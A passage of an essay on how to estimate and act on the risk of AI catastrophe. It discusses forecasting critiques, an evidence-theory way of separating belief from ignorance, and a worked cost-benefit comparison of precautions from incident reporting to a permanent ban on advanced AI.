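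These totals are so large because nearly all the questions are irrelevant to the difference. An examiner who asked only about events with true chances below 1% could show with roughly 3,000 questions that about half as many happened as the cautious forecaster predicted. But nobody has 3,000 comparable questions about AI disasters, and testing estimates of one in a million would take millions of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about extinction, but they overstate the general point when they call such errors undetectable.

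They also suspect that most estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it. They leave aside reasons estimates might be too low, arguing that those who want to restrict other people's freedom carry the burden of proof. For a launch or an aircraft, by contrast, the burden should fall on those who want to go ahead. The right rule for AI depends on whether one sees a developer as a citizen the state wants to restrict or as an operator imposing a risk on others.

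Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and then joined the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts when they say that the risk is not urgent and that restricting AI development would probably increase it, which raises the question of how much. Tetlock and his co-authors made the same point to Taleb, that choosing precautions implies a probability. Hickman also cites a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The forecast rose from 34% in December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022. During that period, *Foreign Policy* published an article saying that Russia probably would not invade, and Al Jazeera published one saying that it would not. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example is a good argument for forecasting wars a few weeks ahead, but it does not show that anyone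 can forecast extinction.

Her argument that people can criticise explicit numbers is stronger, and one of her examples confirms it. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that cut off America's electricity for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures contradict each other, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have found that mistake if the person had only said "very unlikely".

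### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, thinks part of the problem is asking for a probability at all, because most uncertainty about AI catastrophes is epistemic. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

| Question | What you know | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? | One side of six has a star | 1/6 |
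| How far does the evidence leave a star possible? | Only two sides of six cannot be a star | 4/6 |
| What is the probability of a star? | One of the three sides you have seen has a star | 1/3 |

Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, terms from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. The gap between them is ignorance. He writes an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and

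probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the three numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and the formula gives 1/3. Very different opinions can produce the same probability:

| Opinion [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 0.25 / 1 = 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.001 / 0.004 = 25% |

An expert with the opinion in the top row claims to know everything relevant and thinks the odds are three to one against catastrophe, while an expert with the other opinion has almost no evidence either way. An official who hears only "25%" cannot tell which opinion the expert holds, although research would be far more valuable in the second case.

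The difference also matters when an official combines opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's opinion is ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, because both experts add evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their combined weight is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for safety. Dempster's rule, one standard method, then gives a Belief of 0.03/(0.03 + 0.68), or 4.2%. Yager's rule, another standard method, treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

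Lohn admits that these methods can produce paradoxes, and that experts who state a Belief are still trying to quantify the unknowable, with less practice than they have at probabilities. The conversion to a probability is also open to dispute. Another common method, which splits the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety, would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into about 50% instead of 25%. Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on this mathematics. He wants officials to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe, which is a simple way to carry out Aven's proposal.

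### Which precautions are worth their cost

An official may have to act before anyone settles whether the risk is 0.1% or 25%. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause and r the share of the risk that a precaution removes. The precaution saves p × r × L on average, so it is worth its cost if p is greater than

cost / (r × L)

The table applies this to four precautions with invented costs and effects, and to a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output.

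| Precaution | Cost | Risk removed | Saving if p = 0.1% | Saving if p = 25% | Worth its cost if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and tested shutdown procedures | $1 billion | 2% | $2 billion | $500 billion | 0.05% |
| Outside testing and strict security at all leading developers | $20 billion | 10% | $10 billion | $2.5 trillion | 0.2% |
| Five-year halt to training more capable models | $5 trillion | 30% | $30 billion | $7.5 trillion | 17% |
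| Permanent ban on advanced AI | $30 trillion | 90% | $90 billion | $22.5 trillion | 33% |

Sceptics at 0.1% and concerned experts at 25% would both pay for incident reporting and reject the ban, but they would disagree about outside testing and the halt. The tournament's median estimates of the probability of extinction were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Both lie between the thresholds of 0.2% and 17%, so the two groups would choose the same precautions despite their eightfold disagreement. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups also gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

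An official who cannot tell which side is right can average the two estimates, weighting each by the chance that it is correct. Outside testing is then worth its cost if the concerned group has more than about a 1 in 250 chance of being right, while the halt requires a chance of about two in three. Cheap precautions are therefore easy to justify under uncertainty. But anyone can raise the average by naming a high number, so officials should follow Narayanan and Kapoor in demanding reasons before giving an estimate any weight.

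Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk from AI is negligible. Outside testing and security would meet that standard if they prevented more than $20 billion of ordinary damage, such as theft and fraud. If the risk were 0.1%, preventing $10 billion of such damage would be enough.

The choice of L can matter as much as the choice of p. Many people would say that human extinction is far worse than losing a year's output. If L is ten times larger, the halt is worth its cost once p reaches 1.7%, so it would be justified on the estimate of the tournament's AI experts but not on that of its superforecasters. If L is infinite, any reduction in the risk is worth any finite cost, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor compare such arguments to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward justifies belief in God.

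The effect of each precaution is uncertain too. If a halt removed only 10% of the risk, it would not be worth $5 trillion even at a 25% chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. If a halt did that, it would not be justified however high the estimated chance of catastrophe was.
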